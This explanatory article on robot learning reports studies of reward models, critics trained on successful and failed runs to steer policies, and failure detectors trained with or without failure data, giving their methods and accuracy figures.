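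A common test of reward models would have missed the improvement. It checks whether scores rise steadily during successful videos, so a model that tracked only elapsed time could pass. On the new scenes, the correlation between score and time was 0.93 when the model was trained without comparisons or failures and 0.94 when it was trained with both.

In one recording, Robometer's score fell when the robot dropped a marker, while RoboReward's stayed high. When a real robot practised a task, its success rate rose from 20% to 85% with Robometer's rewards, but only to 55% with RoboReward's. RoboReward often gave the maximum reward when the robot had picked up the wrong object.

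### Critics that steer a policy

Engineers can use a robot's failures to steer its actions without changing the policy itself. In *Update-Free On-Policy Steering via Verifiers* (2026), they train a policy by behaviour cloning, run it, and keep both its successes and its failures. They then train a critic on these runs to score possible actions. When the robot next acts, the critic steers the policy towards actions with higher scores.

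Attarian, Ruan and colleagues tested how much the failures matter in *Post-Training, Finetuning, and Steering* (2026). Their basic critic learns to predict 0.99ᵏ for an action taken k steps before a success, and 0 for any action in a failed run. The correct value with 100 steps to go is therefore 0.37 in a successful run and 0 in a failed one. If all the runs are successes, the value depends only on the time remaining, so the critic can learn which actions finish the task sooner, but not which ones lead to failure.

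In simulation, the researchers tested the policy π0.5 on 11 LIBERO tasks it had not been trained on. For comparison, they also fine-tuned it, training it further on 500 of its own successes per task. A critic trained on the same 500 successes improved the policy by about as much as fine-tuning did. The critic did better than fine-tuning when it was trained on 500 runs that included both successes and failures, and better still with 500 successes plus 1,000 failures. Since the mixed set of 500 was no larger than the set of successes, its advantage must have come from the failures, not the amount of data.

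Attarian and colleagues collected 50 runs on a real robot arm for each of four tasks, such as stacking one cup in another, and tested each critic 20 times per task. The critic trained on both successes and failures helped, but the one trained only on successes did not. The first critic probably also had more runs to learn from, so only the simulation separates the effect of including failures from the effect of having more runs.

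Runs from another policy were also useful, as disruptions from other tokamaks were for fusion. A critic trained only on those runs was slightly less effective than one trained on the policy's own runs, but it still beat fine-tuning on successes. A critic trained on an equal mix of both worked at least as well as one trained only on the policy's own runs.

### Alarms that need no failures

Collecting examples of failure is expensive and sometimes dangerous, and nobody can list every way a robot can fail in advance. *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?* (Xu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) therefore trained detectors on successes alone and treated departures from them as signs of failure.

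Their most consistent score, logpZO, uses a network that learns to turn observations from successful demonstrations into random noise with a standard bell-curve distribution. When the robot acts, the network turns each new observation into a list of numbers, Z, and the score is the sum of their squares, |Z|². If the list has 100 numbers, a familiar observation usually scores between 70 and 130, so a score of 200 means the observation is unlike the demonstrations.

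The threshold varies during a run, because a score that is normal while the robot reaches for an object may be abnormal while it holds the object. The researchers score a further set of successful runs, average the scores at each moment to get μₜ, and add a margin hₜ. They choose the margin so that a new successful run will stay below μₜ + hₜ throughout with a chosen probability, such as 95%.

This limits false alarms as long as new runs resemble the ones used to set the threshold. It doesn't guarantee how many failures the detector will catch, because the calculation includes no failures. Tian and colleagues likewise point out that, with only successes, it is extremely hard to control how often a reward model approves a failure.

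Xu and colleagues report balanced accuracy, the average of the share of failures caught and the share of successes left alone. It averaged about 76% in simulation and 74% on two real tasks, folding a towel and cleaning up a spill. These figures use the best of several scores in each test, so any single score would have done somewhat worse. If both shares are 76% and 50 of 1,000 runs fail, a detector catches 38 failures and interrupts 228 good runs. The alarms often coincided with visible events, such as a part slipping from the gripper. The logpZO score took about 0.04 seconds to compute, compared with 1.45 seconds for an earlier method that generates 256 possible plans at each step.

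### Unfamiliar or harmful

Like the detector for new tokamaks, these detectors can flag harmless novelty as danger. Xu and colleagues gave the cleaning robot a green towel after training it with white and grey ones, and put an unfamiliar spatula beside the crumpled towel another robot had to fold. With thresholds set under ordinary conditions, most detectors got worse, and some flagged nearly every run, including successful ones. Thresholds based on successes in the new conditions can correct for this, but someone has to collect those successes first. The researchers noted that many of the successful runs were slow or jerky, so some of the alarms may have been reasonable.

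A failure that looks familiar is more dangerous. In the wet-glasses example, the operator deleted every take in which a glass was dropped. A detector trained on the remaining takes would not flag lifting a wet glass by the rim as unusual, and could raise an alarm only once the glass began to slip.

*VLA-FAIL* (Seligmann, Gospodinov and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer detector that also needs no examples of failure. It checks whether the policy's internal features differ from those in training and whether successive plans contradict each other. The detector often outperformed much slower methods. But the paper acknowledges that it can miss a robot that confidently stops or ignores its instruction, because the features and plans remain consistent. The paper suggests combining the detector with a vision-language model that judges the task itself, although such models can be too optimistic,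 as in the lid and bowl examples.

Training on failures may help a detector recognise some of these cases. The detector in *SAFE* (2025) learned from the internal features of policies during successful and failed runs. In failed runs, these features tended to move into the same region, even across different tasks. The detector raised one alarm when a policy had missed an object but went on to the placing step, a mistake many of the teleoperated robots also made.

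On simulated tasks outside its training, SAFE's AUC was 0.78, compared with 0.71 for an adapted version of logpZO. Both detectors had learned from failures, so the comparison doesn't show how much the failures contributed. The paper's practical argument is stronger. A general-purpose robot constantly encounters new tasks, and a detector that treats everything new as a failure would keep stopping it.

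Reward models can also detect failures. Liang and colleagues tested theirs, Robometer, on 100 real runs, 70 of them failures, using the F1 score, which combines the share of failures caught with the share of alarms that are correct. Robometer averaged 0.81, and RoboReward averaged 0.74. But with so many failures in the test, raising an alarm on every run would score about 0.8. Half of the failures were irreversible, such as drops and spills. An alarm prevents that kind of damage only if it comes early enough, and F1 doesn't measure timing.
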